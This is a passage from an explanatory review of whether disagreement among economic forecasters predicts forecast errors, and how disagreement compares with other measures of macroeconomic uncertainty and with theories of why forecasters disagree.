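In 1994 Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, tested this on the Blue Chip survey, a monthly poll of business economists. He compared the range of the panel's October forecasts for the following year, from 1978 to 1992, with the absolute error of the consensus. For real output the correlation was −0.19, so wider ranges tended to go with slightly smaller errors. Across six variables, including inflation, unemployment and housing starts, the highest correlation was 0.19, for nominal output. Without the outlying forecast for 1982, the correlation for nominal output was −0.31.

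Blue Chip's membership changes from year to year, and a range depends entirely on the two most extreme answers. McNees therefore repeated the exercise with 12 forecasters who had predicted all six variables every year. This time he measured disagreement by the standard deviation and compared it with the average of their individual absolute errors. The correlations were higher, as one would expect with individual errors, but the highest, again for nominal output, was 0.33 and not close to statistically significant.

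McNees took the results as a warning against trusting a consensus merely because forecasters agree. The warning is sound, but 15 years of data cannot support a much stronger conclusion. With 15 observations, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The perfect measure in the example above would be expected to produce a correlation of about 0.30, and the correlation would fall short of significance more than four times out of five.

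### Unusual forecasts in the euro area

Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, used the ECB SPF from 1999 to 2014 to test whether a forecaster's distance from the others predicts accuracy. They examined one-year-ahead forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment. They evaluated both point and density forecasts, and density forecasts scored higher when they placed more probability near the outcome.

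Most of the variation in accuracy was between quarters, with nearly all forecasters doing badly in some and well in others. After removing these shared effects, Rich and Tracy found that forecasters who were further from the rest of the panel tended to be less accurate on both kinds of forecast.

Some of this is again arithmetic. If two forecasters stand 1 point on either side of a consensus that misses by 0.5, their absolute errors are 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1. If the consensus misses by 2, their errors are 1 and 3, which average 2, the same as the consensus. Forecasters who differ from the consensus therefore have larger absolute errors than it does, on average, only if their distance from it exceeds its error or they are on the wrong side of it more often than chance would imply.

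Rich and Tracy also found that forecasters whose forecasts were far from the others' made larger revisions in the next survey. That fits the idea that part of the gap was a mistake they later corrected, though some may have just moved toward the others' forecasts.

These results help a reader decide whether to trust an outlying forecaster, but they do not show whether wide disagreement predicts a large error in the consensus forecast. Removing the effects that all forecasters shared in a given quarter leaves only comparisons between forecasters in the same survey. A measure of economic uncertainty needs to explain the differences between quarters.

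### Do forecasters know how wrong they will be?

Disagreement would look less disappointing as a predictor of forecast errors if forecasters' own stated uncertainty also predicted those errors poorly. One test of stated uncertainty is whether density forecasts are wide enough on average. Another is whether they are wider when errors turn out to be larger.

McNees found little overconfidence in the US SPF. He studied 33 panelists who had each given at least 10 density forecasts of the year's inflation between 1969 and 1993. For each panelist, he calculated intervals that should have contained the outcome 90 percent of the time and counted how often they did. He judged four of the 33 overconfident and none overcautious.

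The test was lenient, however. The panelists averaged about 12 forecasts each, and a panelist with 12 forecasts would still have passed if four of their 90 percent intervals had missed the outcome. McNees found much clearer overconfidence at the edges of the distributions. About 70 percent of the panelists at least once gave zero probability to the range where inflation ended up. There were 53 such misses, 33 of them in 1973 and 1974, the years of the first oil shock and the relaxation of US price controls.

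Forecasters' 90 percent intervals at a four-quarter horizon have covered 78 percent of inflation outcomes and 74 percent of output outcomes. If errors are normally distributed and centered on the forecasts, these figures imply that the true standard deviation was about a third larger than stated for inflation and almost 50 percent larger for output. In 2014, Michael Clements compared ex ante with ex post uncertainty in the US SPF. Rich and Tracy report that he found forecasters overconfident at horizons of a year or more but underconfident at short ones, overstating their uncertainty late in the year.

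Pooling forecasters' densities adds their disagreement to their individual uncertainty. This should help at horizons of a year or more, where the individual densities are too narrow. McNees found that the panel's average distribution was well calibrated even in the tails, where most individuals' distributions were not. At short horizons, the individual densities are already too wide, and the pooled density is wider still.

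Stated uncertainty is about as poor as disagreement at predicting when errors will be larger. McNees correlated each panelist's stated standard deviation with the size of that person's errors over the years. Most correlations were low and insignificant, and some were negative. Panelists who were generally more confident than others were not generally more accurate. Clements likewise found little link between forecasters' stated uncertainty and their later accuracy.

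In the euro area, Rich and colleagues compared the squared errors of year-ahead forecasts with the variances that panelists had stated. If forecasters use their information well, the two should be equal on average and move together. Rich and colleagues found no correspondence between movements in uncertainty and accuracy from 1999 to 2011. Rich and Tracy found that individuals who stated more uncertainty gave less accurate density forecasts, but their point forecasts were no worse than other people's. Their density forecasts may have been less accurate partly because a wide density puts more of its probability far from the outcome even when its center is right.

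Lahiri and Sheng found that realized forecast errors can be a poor match for the uncertainty that SPF panelists state. Their model implies that disagreement plus an estimate of the variance of common shocks should track stated uncertainty more closely than disagreement alone. When they used squared consensus errors as the estimate, the match got worse. For 1969 to 1983, the adjusted r-squared fell from 0.34 with disagreement alone to 0.09 with the sum.

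This probably has more to do with squared errors than with the model. If the true variance is 1 and errors are normal, a squared error is below 0.1 about a quarter of the time and above 2.7 about a tenth of the time. Adding such a noisy quantity to disagreement can obscure whatever information disagreement contains. An apparent failure to predict errors is therefore weaker evidence against either measure than it first seems, but neither measure has much of a record of success.

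### The inflation of 2021

In 2021 US inflation rose far above what almost anyone had forecast. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović 2026) compares the main forecasts with the outcome. The table gives its figures for the SPF, along with the average monthly rate of consumer price inflation, annualized, in the quarter of each survey.

| Survey (2021) | Median forecast (percent) | Interquartile range (points) | Average monthly inflation in the quarter (percent) |
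|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2.48 | 1.39 | 4.4 |
| May | 3.38 | 1.54 | 8.5 |
| August | 5.09 | 2.27 | 4.8 |
| November | 4.62 | 1.25 | 10.0 |

Monthly inflation averaged 6.93 percent over the whole year, so the February median was 4.45 points too low, a miss more than three times the interquartile range. If the forecasts were roughly normally distributed, an interquartile range of 1.39 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.03 points. Someone who used that as the standard deviation of the likely error would have expected a miss this large only once in tens of thousands of forecasts. The squared standard deviation was about 1.1 and the squared consensus error about 19.8, so disagreement made up roughly 5 percent of the typical forecaster's squared error.

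These figures probably overstate the failure. Stevanović warns that the forecasts he collected do not all have the same target, and the SPF medians do not look like forecasts of the 6.93 percent average. Inflation would have had to almost stop in the last three months for the year to average 4.62 percent on that measure. The medians may instead refer to the current quarter. Even then, the spread was too narrow. The February forecast fell short by about 2 points, which put the outcome well outside the middle half of the panel's forecasts, and disagreement made up about a fifth of the typical squared error.

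The timing was no better. The range widened a little in May and reached its highest level in August, after several months of rapid price increases. By November it was narrower than it had been in February, although monthly inflation was above 10 percent in both October and November. Forecasters had moved apart while they were working out what had happened, then come together again. In the Blue Chip survey, too, the gap between the ten highest and ten lowest forecasts peaked in June, at 1.5 points, and fell to 0.2 by December. (By then most of the year's price data were in, so that narrowing is less surprising.)

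Stevanović attributes the miss to forecasters and their models all having learned mainly from the calm decades after the mid-1980s. He shows that a simple statistical model estimated on the full history predicted about 3.5 percent, while the same model estimated only on 1973 to 1980 came much closer to the outcome. He argues that supply disruptions and rising commodity prices could have led a forecaster to use the 1970s as a guide at the time, though that choice is much easier in hindsight. If he is right, part of the consensus error was a mistake that nearly everyone made rather than an unforeseeable event, but neither would have appeared in the spread of forecasts.

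### The direction of the error

A wide spread might also indicate which way the consensus is likely to be wrong. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, examined this for forecasts of US growth over the following four quarters. They grouped the quarters from 1994 to early 2025 by whether SPF disagreement was above or below its median, and by an index of hidden dissent. The index measures how closely the language in the minutes of the Federal Reserve's policy committee resembles that of members who formally vote against a decision. The table shows the average amount by which growth exceeded the SPF median, in percentage points, with 31 quarters in each cell.

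| | Narrow SPF spread | Wide SPF spread |
|---|---|---|
| Little hidden dissent | −0.99 | −0.40 |
| Much hidden dissent | +0.55 | +0.48 |

Growth tended to fall short of the forecast when the minutes contained little dissent and to exceed it when they contained a lot. This was true whether the SPF spread was narrow or wide. Averaged across levels of dissent, the error was −0.22 points after a narrow spread and +0.04 after a wide one.

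Disagreement can measure uncertainty without predicting the direction of forecast errors, because uncertainty concerns their likely size. Large errors in both directions should be more common when forecasts are widely spread. But because disagreement does not predict direction, an increase in it gives readers no reason to adjust the consensus forecast up or down.

In a test closer to the question of size, Ortiz and Rodrigo built a model that predicts the whole distribution of growth from 123 published economic and financial series, then added SPF disagreement to it. If disagreement indicated when the distribution was wide, the predictions should have improved. Over 70 forecasts ending between late 2008 and early 2026, their overall score worsened by 0.07 percent, practically no change. A version that also included financial conditions improved the score for the lower part of the distribution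 by almost 5 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The test is demanding because disagreement may well carry information that the 123 series already contain.

### Few independent episodes

The 70 forecasts in that test overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 70 independent forecasts would. Year-ahead forecasts made in consecutive quarters share three of their four target quarters, so a surprise in one quarter affects four consecutive forecast errors. Ortiz and Rodrigo estimate that their sample is equivalent to about twenty independent observations. With a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

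The next table shows how much data a researcher would need if disagreement measured the error variance perfectly. It assumes normally distributed errors and equal numbers of calm and turbulent years. The last column gives a rough estimate of the sample size needed for an 80% chance of finding a significant correlation.

| Error variance in calm and turbulent years | Expected correlation with squared errors | Independent observations needed |
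|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.14 | about 410 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.30 | about 85 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.40 | about 45 |

The US SPF has existed for less than sixty years and the ECB SPF for less than thirty, so at a one-year horizon neither has produced enough separate outcomes for the middle case. Disagreement in actual surveys is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, which increases the number of outcomes needed.

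Large errors bunch together as well, so a few episodes can decide the result. If the error for 2021 was 4.45 points, its square is about equal to the sum of the squared errors from twenty years in which the consensus missed by 1 point. A sample that ends in 2020 and one that ends in 2022 could therefore give different answers about the same panel. In the Blue Chip results, leaving out a single year moved a correlation from 0.19 to −0.31. Shocks also differ in how much warning forecasters get. Forecasters had argued about the Reagan tax cuts for months before Congress passed them, so the tax cuts could have widened the spread in advance, whereas Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 probably could not. An average over a handful of such events depends on which kind was more common.

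Comparing many forecasts made at the same time provides more observations without waiting for more years to pass. Ramdowar (2026) did this in *When AI Advisors Agree*, using AI forecasts of returns on 232 assets, mostly shares. Seven sets of instructions, all run on versions of Google's Gemini model, produced the forecasts in four batches between April and July 2026. The average forecast missed by 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement and by 21.1 points in the quarter with the most.

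Disagreement thus seemed to predict errors well, but the errors of a rule that always predicts no change in price rose almost identically, from 9.9 to 21.2 points. The AI forecasts disagreed more about volatile assets, which are hard for anyone to predict, and past volatility better predicted which forecasts would have small errors. The data come from the author's own company. They contain 928 outcomes, but the four forecast periods overlap, so a single market swing could have affected most of the outcomes at once.

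## Comparison with other measures of economic uncertainty

Economists can also estimate uncertainty without asking forecasters for probabilities. Some use financial prices. The VIX index, for example, is the volatility that option prices imply for US shares over the next 30 days. Others count newspaper articles about uncertainty, measure how much outcomes vary across firms, or use forecast errors to estimate how large a good forecast's error was likely to be at each date. These measures are all indirect, but if disagreement is a good proxy for uncertainty, it should at least rise and fall with most of them.

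### Measuring what cannot be predicted

Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng (2015), in *Measuring Uncertainty*, define the uncertainty of a series, such as industrial production, by the size of the error that even the best forecast would probably make:

uncertainty at t, for h months ahead = √E[(outcome at t + h − best forecast at t)², given information at t]

A series can vary a great deal without being uncertain. For example, a 3 percent fall in output during a recession that everyone foresaw makes output more variable but not more uncertain.

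To estimate macroeconomic uncertainty, Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng (2015) condense 132 monthly macroeconomic series and 147 financial ones into a few common factors and use these to forecast each macroeconomic series. They then subtract the forecasts from the outcomes to get the forecast errors.

Next, they estimate how the variance of each series' errors changes over time, using a stochastic volatility model. In its simplest form,

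log variance this month = a + b × log variance last month + random shock

In an ARCH model, a larger squared error in one period directly raises the variance expected in the next. In a stochastic volatility model, the variance has its own shocks, which researchers estimate from the whole pattern of errors. A run of large errors is therefore stronger evidence that the variance has risen than a single large error, which may be chance.

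Finally, they average the uncertainty of the 132 series, so the index measures uncertainty that is widespread across the economy. If every series starts with an error standard deviation of 1, doubling it for one series raises the index by less than 1 percent, while doubling it for half of the series raises the index by 50 percent.

Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng's index of macroeconomic uncertainty has three large peaks, around the recessions of the mid-1970s, the early 1980s and 2007–09. Nicholas Bloom, in *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (2009), counted 17 jumps in stock market volatility since the early 1960s. Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng conclude that large rises in uncertainty are much rarer than the popular proxies suggest, but bigger and longer-lasting. They also conclude that much of the movement in the proxies has causes other than uncertainty.

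The dispersion of profits across firms can change while uncertainty stays the same. Suppose a grocer's profits always grow half as fast as the economy and a builder's twice as fast. If everyone correctly expects the economy to grow by 2 percent, profits grow by 1 and 4 percent, a gap of 3 points. If everyone correctly expects it to shrink by 4 percent, profits fall by 2 and 8 percent, a gap of 6 points. Dispersion is twice as large in the second case, although everyone forecast the economy correctly in both.

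Forecasts can spread out even when no forecaster has become less certain. Suppose two economists make the same forecast when there is no tax cut, but one believes that a dollar of tax cuts adds 50 cents to GDP and the other believes it adds $1.50. When Congress passes a cut worth 1 percent of GDP, their forecasts move one percentage point apart, though each economist may be as confident as before.

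### Indices from survey errors

Jo and Sekkel (2016), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Through the Lens of Professional Forecasters*, let the SPF panel do the forecasting. They took the errors of the panel's median forecasts for the current quarter, from late 1968 to mid-2015, for GDP, industrial production, unemployment and housing starts. They then split each error into a shared part and a part specific to the indicator:

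error = loading × common factor + indicator's own error

The variances of the common factor and of each variable's own error change over time, and the index is the standard deviation of the common factor. The loading on the common factor is fixed at 1 for GDP and estimated at 1.39 for industrial production. If the common factor and GDP's own error both have a variance of 1, the common factor accounts for half the variance of GDP forecast errors, and this share rises to four fifths if the common factor's variance rises to 4 while the variance of GDP's own error stays at 1.

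An index built from only four indicators moves much like the one built from nearly 300 series. It peaks in the recessions of 1973–75, 1980 and 2007–09. The recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 barely register in it, but they appear in the errors specific to unemployment and, to a lesser extent, in those specific to GDP and industrial production.

Disagreement tracks Jo and Sekkel's uncertainty index quite well. They averaged the interquartile ranges of the forecasts for the four indicators, and this average has its three major spikes in the same recessions as the index. For single indicators, disagreement and the estimated size of forecast errors follow similar paths but differ substantially in some episodes. Disagreement is also much more volatile from quarter to quarter.

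Some of that difference comes from the method. Jo and Sekkel assume that the log of each variance follows a random walk, and their procedure estimates the variance in one quarter partly from the quarters on either side. This makes the index smooth and means that nobody could have calculated the 1980 value in 1980. Disagreement is calculated from one survey at a time, without such smoothing.

An uncertainty index based on forecast errors also depends on which data and forecasts are used. When Jo and Sekkel calculated errors from the first official figures, uncertainty was higher in 1973–75 and 1980 than in 2007–09. With the figures as revised by 2015, it was highest in 2007–09. When they replaced the survey forecasts with those of a simple statistical model, measured uncertainty was considerably higher throughout. Such an index therefore measures how hard the economy was to predict for a particular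 forecaster.

They then estimated how the economy responds to an unexpected rise in each measure. GDP, investment and consumption fell and stayed low for years after a rise in their index or in that of Jurado and colleagues. The falls after a rise in disagreement or the VIX were very small and brief, and strong rebounds followed. Surprise changes in their index accounted for about a quarter of the unexpected variation in GDP two years ahead.

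Jo and Sekkel's test gives their index an advantage over disagreement, so it does not clearly show that disagreement misses the uncertainty that matters for output. The index includes errors in forecasting GDP and industrial production, so an unforeseen recession raises it in the same quarter in which output falls. Their equations let uncertainty affect output within the quarter, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that no ordering is obviously right and report that their findings hold when the order is changed, but the index keeps its advantage because it still includes errors about output.

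### Rossi and Sekhposyan's index

Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan's *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Indices Based on Nowcast and Forecast Error Distributions* (2015) uses forecast errors more simply. It ranks each new error among all the errors on record and expresses the rank as a value between 0 and 1. If growth exceeds the forecast by enough to put the error at the 95th percentile, the value is 0.95. If growth falls short by enough to put the error at the 3rd percentile, the value is 0.03. Values far from 0.5 in either direction indicate high uncertainty, and the direction shows whether the surprise was good or bad.

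Clements and Galvão (2017) point out in *Model and Survey Estimates of the Term Structure of US Macroeconomic Uncertainty* that the forecast-error measure is ex post, because it can be calculated only once the outcome is known. It also relies on one error at a time, so a lucky forecast in a turbulent quarter makes uncertainty look low.

In later work with the SPF's density forecasts, Rossi and Sekhposyan separated disagreement from the uncertainty in the panel's combined forecast. The arithmetic is the same as for point forecasts. If two forecasters put the chance that output will shrink at 10 and 50 percent, and it does shrink, the outcome counts as 1 and their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. The combined forecast of 30 percent has a squared error of 0.49, and the remaining 0.04 is the variance of the two probabilities, or disagreement. Repeating the calculation for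 the chance that growth falls below each possible rate, not just zero, covers the whole distribution.

Besides disagreement, the uncertainty of the combined forecast can be high because the panel gives a wide distribution, because outcomes are volatile, or because the distribution is centered in the wrong place. Economists have used each of these as a measure of uncertainty. Published measures conflict partly because they capture different components of this total.

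### Survey and model estimates by horizon

Clements and Galvão tested whether a statistical model's uncertainty estimates match its forecast errors better than SPF panelists' estimates match theirs. For each horizon, they estimated a regression that predicts annual growth or inflation from past quarterly data, five monthly indicators and daily share prices, using only figures that panelists could have seen at the time. They derived the model's uncertainty from how well the regression fits past data. For 1983 to 2014, the table compares this uncertainty with the average standard deviation that panelists stated, and compares both with the typical size (root mean squared error) of the errors that followed.

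| Target and horizon | Panelists, stated | Panel median, actual error | Model, stated | Model, actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, 8 quarters | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.91 | 1.64 |
| Output growth, 4 quarters | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Output growth, 1 quarter | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Inflation, 8 quarters | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
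| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

One quarter ahead, the model and the panel were about equally accurate, but panelists were too cautious, stating several times as much uncertainty as the model. The model, if anything, understated uncertainty. Its errors were more than twice as large as its uncertainty estimates implied, although the difference could be due to chance.

Even this comparison depends on what panelists were trying to predict. If they were predicting the fully revised GDP figures, their typical error for output one quarter ahead was 0.81 points, so their stated uncertainty of 0.46 points was too low. The corresponding error for inflation was 0.36 points, so their stated uncertainty about inflation still looked too high.

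Clements and Galvão did not test disagreement, but their figures allow a rough estimate of it. Eight quarters ahead, the combined distribution for output growth had a standard deviation of 1.15, compared with an average of 1.00 for the individual distributions. By Wallis's formula, the standard deviation across forecasters was therefore at most about 0.6 points, well under half of the actual error. One quarter ahead, the same calculation gives about 0.2, not far below the actual error of 0.27. Disagreement is closer to the size of errors at short horizons, as the common-shock model implies. However, these figures are averages over 32 years, so they don't show whether any of the measures rose at the right times.

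### Dispersion in business surveys

Rüdiger Bachmann, Steffen Elstner and Eric Sims (2013), in *Uncertainty and Economic Activity*, used surveys of firms instead of economists. Each month the Ifo institute in Munich asks German manufacturers whether they expect their production to rise, stay the same or fall over the next three months. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the answers, counting them as 1, 0 and −1:

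dispersion = √[share up + share down − (share up − share down)²]

If 30 percent of firms expect a rise and 20 percent a fall, dispersion is √(0.5 − 0.01), or 0.70. If 80 percent expect a fall and none expect a rise, it is 0.40. Dispersion can therefore decrease in a deep slump that every firm expects.

The Ifo survey also asks firms what has happened to their production, so Bachmann, Elstner and Sims could compare each firm's expectation with its later answers. The spread of the resulting forecast errors across firms was strongly correlated with the earlier disagreement, which they took as support for using disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty. Production fell after a surprise increase in either measure and recovered fairly quickly. In the United States, where they measured disagreement with the Philadelphia Fed's survey of manufacturers, the fall lasted longer.

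Bachmann, Elstner and Sims found that disagreement tracks the standard deviation of forecast errors across firms. This is good evidence that disagreement measures the uncertainty firms face individually. It is much weaker evidence that disagreement measures uncertainty about the whole economy, because a standard deviation across firms removes any error they all share. If every firm expects stable production and production then falls by the same amount at each one, the errors are identical and their standard deviation is zero. Critics of the proxy mostly accept that it tracks idiosyncratic errors but worry that it misses common shocks.

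Firms also know much more about their own order books than economists know about GDP. A result about firms' production plans may not hold for a panel of professional forecasters who are all predicting the same number.

### How closely the measures agree

Most published correlations between these measures are positive and moderate. Bloom found that stock market volatility was about 0.6 standard deviations higher when the dispersion of Livingston GDP forecasts was one standard deviation higher. Jurado and colleagues found a correlation of around 0.5 between their index and the stock market volatility implied by option prices.

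Implied volatility and the macroeconomic uncertainty index diverged most clearly in the October 1987 crash, when implied volatility reached one of its highest levels on record but the index rose only slightly. No recession followed. Jo and Sekkel note that several peaks in the VIX reflect financial episodes that never spread to the rest of the economy. The VIX also rises when investors become less willing to bear risk, even if they think the risks are unchanged.

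Some of the positive correlations provide little information about uncertainty. The economic policy uncertainty index of Baker, Bloom and Davis combines newspaper counts and expiring tax provisions with forecaster disagreement, so it would be correlated with disagreement even if the newspaper counts were pure noise. Nearly all the measures also rise in recessions, which is enough to make them correlated. Kozeniauskas and colleagues allowed for this and found that some common measures still move together more than the business cycle alone would explain. These measures do seem to share a component, though it does not account for all the variation in any of them.

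### Agreed and disagreed uncertainty

In recent work, Gambetti and colleagues use the differences between disagreement and other measures to distinguish two types of uncertainty. They argue that indices built from the variance of forecast errors combine both types. In their model, "agreed uncertainty" comes from larger economic shocks, which lower disagreement, and "disagreed uncertainty" comes from noisier private information, which raises it. They therefore classify an increase in the index by whether disagreement among US consumers falls or rises at the same time.

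Agreed uncertainty is estimated to reduce output substantially, while disagreed uncertainty has no discernible effect. If this is right, a researcher who uses disagreement as a proxy for harmful uncertainty has the sign wrong, because the damaging episodes occur when disagreement is low. This might also help explain why Jo and Sekkel found such small and brief effects after a rise in disagreement, although their measure came from professional forecasters rather than consumers.

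The result depends on the model used to sort the shocks. In the model of Kozeniauskas and colleagues, greater volatility can raise disagreement, and the rule that Gambetti and colleagues use would then count it as disagreed uncertainty. The disagreement index of Gambetti and colleagues also falls when most consumers expect conditions to worsen, so high uncertainty with low disagreement may partly identify moments when a downturn was already obvious. Some of the later fall in output would then be due to the bad news rather than to uncertainty about it.

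### Why the correlations cannot decide between measures

Uncertainty is not observed directly, so a low correlation between two measures does not show which of them is wrong. If two measures each have a correlation of 0.7 with true uncertainty and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other will be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. It would also be 0.49 if one measure were perfect and the other had a correlation of 0.49 with true uncertainty, so a published correlation of 0.5 fits both cases. If the errors are related, for instance because both measures react to bad news, two poor measures can be highly correlated.

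The measures also cover different variables and periods. The VIX covers share prices over the next 30 days, Jo and Sekkel's index covers the current quarter, and economists often calculate SPF disagreement for forecasts a year ahead. Investors could reasonably be nervous about next month while economists are as sure as usual about next year.

Each index also depends on the assumptions of its model. Jurado and colleagues estimated theirs with revised data for the whole period, so it reflects better figures than anyone had at the time and knowledge of how the economy later behaved. A forecaster in 1973 who had never seen an oil embargo had less information. Disagreement, by contrast, is calculated from forecasts that people made with the information they had. When it differs from the index, it may reflect confusion at the time that a model estimated decades later does not capture, or differences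 of opinion unrelated to uncertainty.

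## Why forecasters disagree

Forecasters can disagree because they have different information, believe different theories, or answer carelessly, and any of these can produce the same spread of forecasts. In the simplest textbook models, everyone understands the economy and sees the same data, so nobody disagrees. Economists have relaxed these assumptions in several ways, each with different implications for when the spread widens, how it changes with the forecast horizon, and whether the same people differ from the rest year after year.

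### Infrequent updating

Following the news takes effort, so forecasters may rethink their views only occasionally. In *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations*, Mankiw, Reis and Wolfers (2004) tested a "sticky information" model of this behavior. In the model, a fixed share of people each month learn the full current state of the economy and make the best possible forecast. The rest rely on what they knew when they last updated, so people disagree only because they updated at different times.

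The model implies that disagreement widens after a large change in the economy and then narrows. This would happen if, for example, everyone expected inflation of 10 percent, a new policy brought it down to 4 percent for good, and a random 10 percent of forecasters updated their forecasts each month.

| Months after the change | Share who have updated at least once | Standard deviation of forecasts (points) |
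|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 7 | 52% | 3.0 |
| 24 | 92% | 1.6 |

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979 and reduced US inflation from 11 percent to 4 percent over three years. In the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, inflation expectations fell slowly and spread out, and for a time they formed two clusters. In the model, one cluster consists of people who have noticed the change and the other of people who have not.

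To test the model over a longer period, Mankiw and colleagues estimated what a well-informed person would have forecast in each month since the 1950s, then calculated the spread that would result if people updated at a given rate. An updating rate of 10 percent a month, or once every ten months on average, best matched the Livingston forecasts. The predicted interquartile range had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual one and was only 0.18 points too wide on average. The correlation overstates the model's fit a little because they chose the updating rate to maximize it, but they did not fit the rate to the average width.

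Professional economists are unlikely to look at the data only every ten months, since SPF panelists receive the latest official figures with the questionnaire. The ten-month estimate may instead reflect how often they reconsider their overall view. *The Role of Macroeconomic, Policy, and Forecaster Uncertainty in Forecast Dispersion* (Li and Tay, 2017), an earlier draft of their study of the US SPF, offers some support for this. Disagreement about output growth jumped in the first survey of each year, perhaps because forecasters reassess their views then.

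The model also underestimates disagreement among consumers, whose actual interquartile range was about 4 points wider than predicted. It doesn't explain why disagreement was greater when inflation was high, because people in the model have a reason to disagree only when conditions change. When Mankiw and colleagues simulated 500 alternative 50-year histories, disagreement reliably rose with changes in inflation but not with its level.

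### Noisy signals

Forecasters may instead follow the economy continuously but see it imperfectly, through the private signals described in the section on mathematics. If all signals are equally precise, a shock should not affect disagreement, because a jump in inflation raises everyone's signal by the same amount without increasing the noise that makes their forecasts differ.

In *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008) compared two models, one in which forecasters update infrequently and one in which they receive noisy signals. They identified unexpected changes in monetary policy, technology and oil prices, then tracked inflation forecasts after each one in the Michigan, SPF and Blue Chip surveys. Average forecasts lagged behind inflation, and the errors took six months to a year to halve. Both models predict such a lag, but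 only the infrequent-updating model predicts that disagreement will rise after a shock. Except among consumers after oil shocks, disagreement did not discernibly rise, which favors the noisy-signal model.

Another result favors infrequent updating. Forecast errors shrank at similar rates after every type of shock, as they would if people updated at a fixed rate. If people instead could not watch everything, they should pay most attention to the shocks that matter most, and so learn about those faster. Neither model, in its simplest form, fits all the evidence.

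The finding that shocks leave disagreement unchanged seems to conflict with the evidence that disagreement rises when inflation changes sharply. But Mankiw and colleagues looked at all changes in inflation, while Coibion and Gorodnichenko looked only at the effects of shocks they could identify. The three main types of shock they studied together explain 30 to 50 percent of the variance of inflation, and some of the remaining changes may have divided forecasters more. The shocks could also have increased disagreement by too little to detect.

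### Different models and starting beliefs

Forecasters may disagree even when they all have the same information, a possibility that both of these accounts leave out. Clements and colleagues report that when the Philadelphia Fed asked SPF panelists how they worked, most said they used a mathematical model and then adjusted its results by judgment. Two people with the same data can easily choose different models or adjust the results differently.

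The forecast horizon helps separate the two explanations. If growth tends to return to a long-run mean, forecasters' different information about the present matters less at longer horizons, and their different views of the mean matter more. Suppose two forecasters differ by 1 point in their readings of current growth and by 1 point in their views of its long-run mean, and 85 percent of any distance from the mean carries over from one quarter to the next. The difference in current readings then contributes 0.85 points to the gap between their forecasts one quarter ahead, and the difference over the mean contributes 0.15 points. Eight quarters ahead, the contributions are about 0.27 and 0.73 points.

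| Quarters ahead | Gap due to different readings of the present (points) | Gap due to different long-run views (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do Forecasters Disagree?*, found that disagreement was greatest at long horizons, where private information has limited value, and that forecasters' differences persisted over time. They concluded that these differences came from forecasters' models or prior beliefs (their views before seeing new data) rather than from differences in information. Disagreement was also greatest in recessions, when forecasters seemed to give more weight to their prior beliefs.

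Binder and colleagues note that their data extend only two years ahead. The survey also asks about calendar years, so disagreement falls at short horizons partly because much of the year has already happened. Forecasts for single quarters avoid this problem. Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, reports SPF disagreement about quarterly output growth from 1990 to 2017. The standard deviation averaged 0.22 points for the current quarter and 0.20 for the same quarter a year later, so disagreement did not increase with the horizon. This still supports the argument about long-run views. Quarterly growth is much less persistent than in the example above, so if forecasters differed only in what they knew about the present, their year-ahead forecasts should have been almost identical.

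In *Fundamental disagreement*, Andrade, Crump and colleagues (2016) looked much further ahead. The shortest horizon in their Blue Chip data for 1986 to 2013 is one quarter and the longest is six to eleven years, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. Forecasters disagreed even at the longest horizon. As the horizon lengthened, disagreement declined for output growth, stayed roughly flat for inflation, and rose for the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate.

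The pattern for the policy rate makes sense if forecasters expect the Federal Reserve to move gradually, as Andrade and colleagues infer they do. Forecasters would then have little to disagree about in predicting next quarter's rate, but could still differ widely about where the rate will eventually settle.

However, forecasters can disagree about the long run even when they share the same model. *Noisy Information and Fundamental Disagreement* (Eusepi, Crump and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the same work, reproduced these patterns with forecasters who start from the same beliefs and receive equally precise signals. In its model, the long-run mean drifts and nobody observes it directly, so forecasters who receive different signals estimate it differently. According to a later draft, such models explain the average pattern across horizons better than they explain how medium- and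 long-term disagreement changes over time.

Researchers also risk using "different models" as a label for any disagreement they can't otherwise explain. Coibion and Gorodnichenko declined to test the idea for this reason, since a researcher who can assign any model to any forecaster can account for any spread. They also cite evidence that people disagree about past inflation and that these perceptions strongly predict their expectations of future inflation, so these people differ in their information at least as much as in their models.

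### Incentives

Forecasters may also publish numbers that differ from their beliefs, either staying near the consensus to avoid embarrassment or moving away from it to gain publicity. For example, if 20 forecasters all expect growth of 2.5 percent and newspapers will mention only the most accurate, a forecaster who publishes 2.5 would share any success with the other 19. A forecast of 3.5 is less likely to be right, but if it were, that forecaster would get all the attention.

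David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum examined why forecasters disagree in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), using twenty years of Blue Chip forecasts of output growth. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it by a wide margin. The size of these departures varied by industry, as one would expect if publicity mattered more to some employers than others. Differences in information would not obviously produce that pattern.

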